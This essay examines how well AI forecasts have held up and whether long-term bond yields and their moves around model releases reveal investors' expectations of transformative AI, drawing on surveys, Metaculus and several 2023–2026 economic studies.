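Forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. Between surveys held one year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters were updating too little, though a revision doesn't prove the earlier date wrong.

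Sceptics made the same mistake. Ramani and Wang cited a claim that another tenfold increase in computing power was impractical because the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more. In 2025, five technology companies invested about $448 billion, much of it in data centres. Ramani and Wang also thought that high-quality training text might run out by 2026, but models have continued to improve.

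Forecasts of practical effects have erred in the opposite direction. Ramani and Wang mention a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021. Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. That period has not ended, but American unemployment is 4.1%, far below that range. The figures so far fit Ramani and Wang's own expectation that AI would raise productivity much as earlier inventions had.

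This record supports the view that progress will be fast in the laboratory and change will be slow outside it. The support is weaker than it looks, because Karnofsky's position also predicts this record for every year until the transformation begins.

In the same survey of researchers, the median date for "full automation of labour" was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that are better at every task. Firms would also have to adopt the machines, which could take time, but 69 years is longer than almost any past technology took to spread. Sarma and colleagues note that differences in wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Some of the 69-year gap may therefore exist only because respondents hadn't compared their two answers.

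Forecast dates for general AI can move later even while models' test scores rise. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a single system will have general abilities, including passing a demanding conversation test and controlling a robot. The four leading American developers released major models on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The median forecast moved later around the time of 13 of these dates.

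That is reasonable if forecasters had expected even more from the new model, or if it was no better with robots. On other questions, such as whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, even those 13 releases seem to have raised forecasters' estimates on average. A date on Metaculus therefore depends heavily on which abilities the question requires.

### Why interest rates might reveal expectations

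Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong, so economists have looked for signs of transformative AI in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing would let lenders charge higher rates.

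A standard formula combines these motives:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − ½γ² × variance of growth

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The last term accounts for people saving more because the future is uncertain. With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 2%, *γ* equal to 1 and no uncertainty, the rate is 3%. With expected growth of 10% instead, the rate would be 11%.

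Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared countries and found higher real interest rates where people expected faster growth. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a transformation, but they say little about smaller probabilities. Take a bond that pays $1 after inflation in 30 years. In an ordinary future, investors discount it at 3% a year. In a transformed one, growth is 2% for ten years and then 10% for twenty, and they discount it at about 8.3%. If they give the transformed future a 20% chance, the bond's price is:

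0.8 × e^(−0.03 × 30) + 0.2 × e^(−0.083 × 30) ≈ $0.34

That price corresponds to a yield of only 3.6%, because a dollar is worth so much less to people in the rich future that this future hardly affects the price. The last column of the table covers the case where a dollar would be worth nothing in the transformed future, because everyone either has died or has all they want.

| Chance of transformation | Real yield if growth rises to 10% | Real yield if a dollar becomes worthless |
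|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

In August 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3%, near an 18-year high, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). By this arithmetic, even if investors gave transformation a 10% or 20% chance, that yield would move by only a fraction of a percentage point. Ordinary news about inflation or government debt can easily move it as much.

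### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in bond yields around AI news may be more informative than the level of yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around the same 30 release dates. It uses bonds rather than shares because share prices also depend on companies' expected profits, which can rise even if AI doesn't transform the economy.

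Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, yields would be expected to rise if the releases were good news about AI. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier.

To check whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and calculated how yields had moved around them. After allowing for the many bonds tested, the probability of falls as large as the real ones occurring by chance was about 4% with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date. With 30 days on either side it was 13%, so the evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

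Long-term yields ended the period higher than they began it. If each of 30 releases had lowered yields by 0.1 points, the releases alone would have reduced them by about three points. Either other news pushed yields up by more than that, or a typical release has a smaller effect than it appears to. Many of the windows also overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from that of the next.

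If the effect is real, the formula above allows two explanations, both of which would be odd results of releasing a better model. Either the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, assuming *γ* is 2, or it lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points.

Other economists are also optimistic about AI but use a different model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The paper distinguishes between kinds of household. If most of the gains go to people who own shares, a worker who fears losing her job may save more in safe bonds even as the economy booms.

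Kung and Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If investors became more optimistic about AI, they would expect faster growth to bring the government more tax revenue. That would make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. The difference might reflect who investors expect to profit, since a closed model concentrates the gains among fewer people. Whatever the reason, researchers can get opposite results for the effect of AI news on yields depending on which releases they choose.

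### The rise in yields in 2026

Yields rose in 2026, as Chow and colleagues would expect. The ten-year US yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to expectations of faster productivity growth. If yields rose by one percentage point, these expectations would account for about 0.14 points. In the 30-year example above, a 0.14-point rise would correspond to about a 5% chance of transformation.

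AI can also raise bond yields even if no one expects it to transform the economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Reuters. They are competing with the government for lenders, who can therefore demand higher interest rates. These companies expect their data centres to make money, but that could happen in an economy growing at 2.5%.

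Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution attributes high long-term yields to government debt rather than AI. In Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, he treats a sharp fall in AI shares in November as a natural experiment. The ten-year yield fell with the shares, but the yield investors demand for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now did not. He thinks it would have fallen too if AI had been holding long-term yields up.

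His test is better at ruling out effects of the current boom than expectations of a distant transformation, because investors who decide that AI companies have borrowed too much can still expect a transformation in the late 2030s. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) also reported that shares and yields fell together in October, when ten-year yields dropped by about 0.17 percentage points in a week. Investors often buy government bonds when they are worried about shares, so the two would fall together whether or not AI had raised yields.

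The timing of the rise in long-term interest rates doesn't fit well with explanations based on AI. Noahpinion's *Are we watching the U.S. go bankrupt?*, from August, points out that most of the rise outside Japan came between 2021 and 2023. Much of that was before ChatGPT had attracted investors' attention. By August, rates had risen only a few tenths of a percentage point since early 2026.

### Why prices may hide what investors believe

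Even investors with strong views about AI may not move interest rates much. Growth also changes what money can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues against Chow and colleagues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of today's goods, a dollar would be worth less to people in 2050 because they would be richer. But if AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, many would save heavily to afford it, and rates could fall.

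Betting on a transformation is also unattractive. An investor who expects yields to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. She has to pay the interest on them in the meantime, and she may run out of money if yields fall for several years before they rise. If she is right about a boom, she collects her winnings when people are already rich and an extra dollar matters less. If she is right about extinction, she can benefit only by spending borrowed money beforehand, and few lenders would give her a large loan to do that. The people most convinced that transformative AI is near may therefore have little influence on the price of a 30-year bond.
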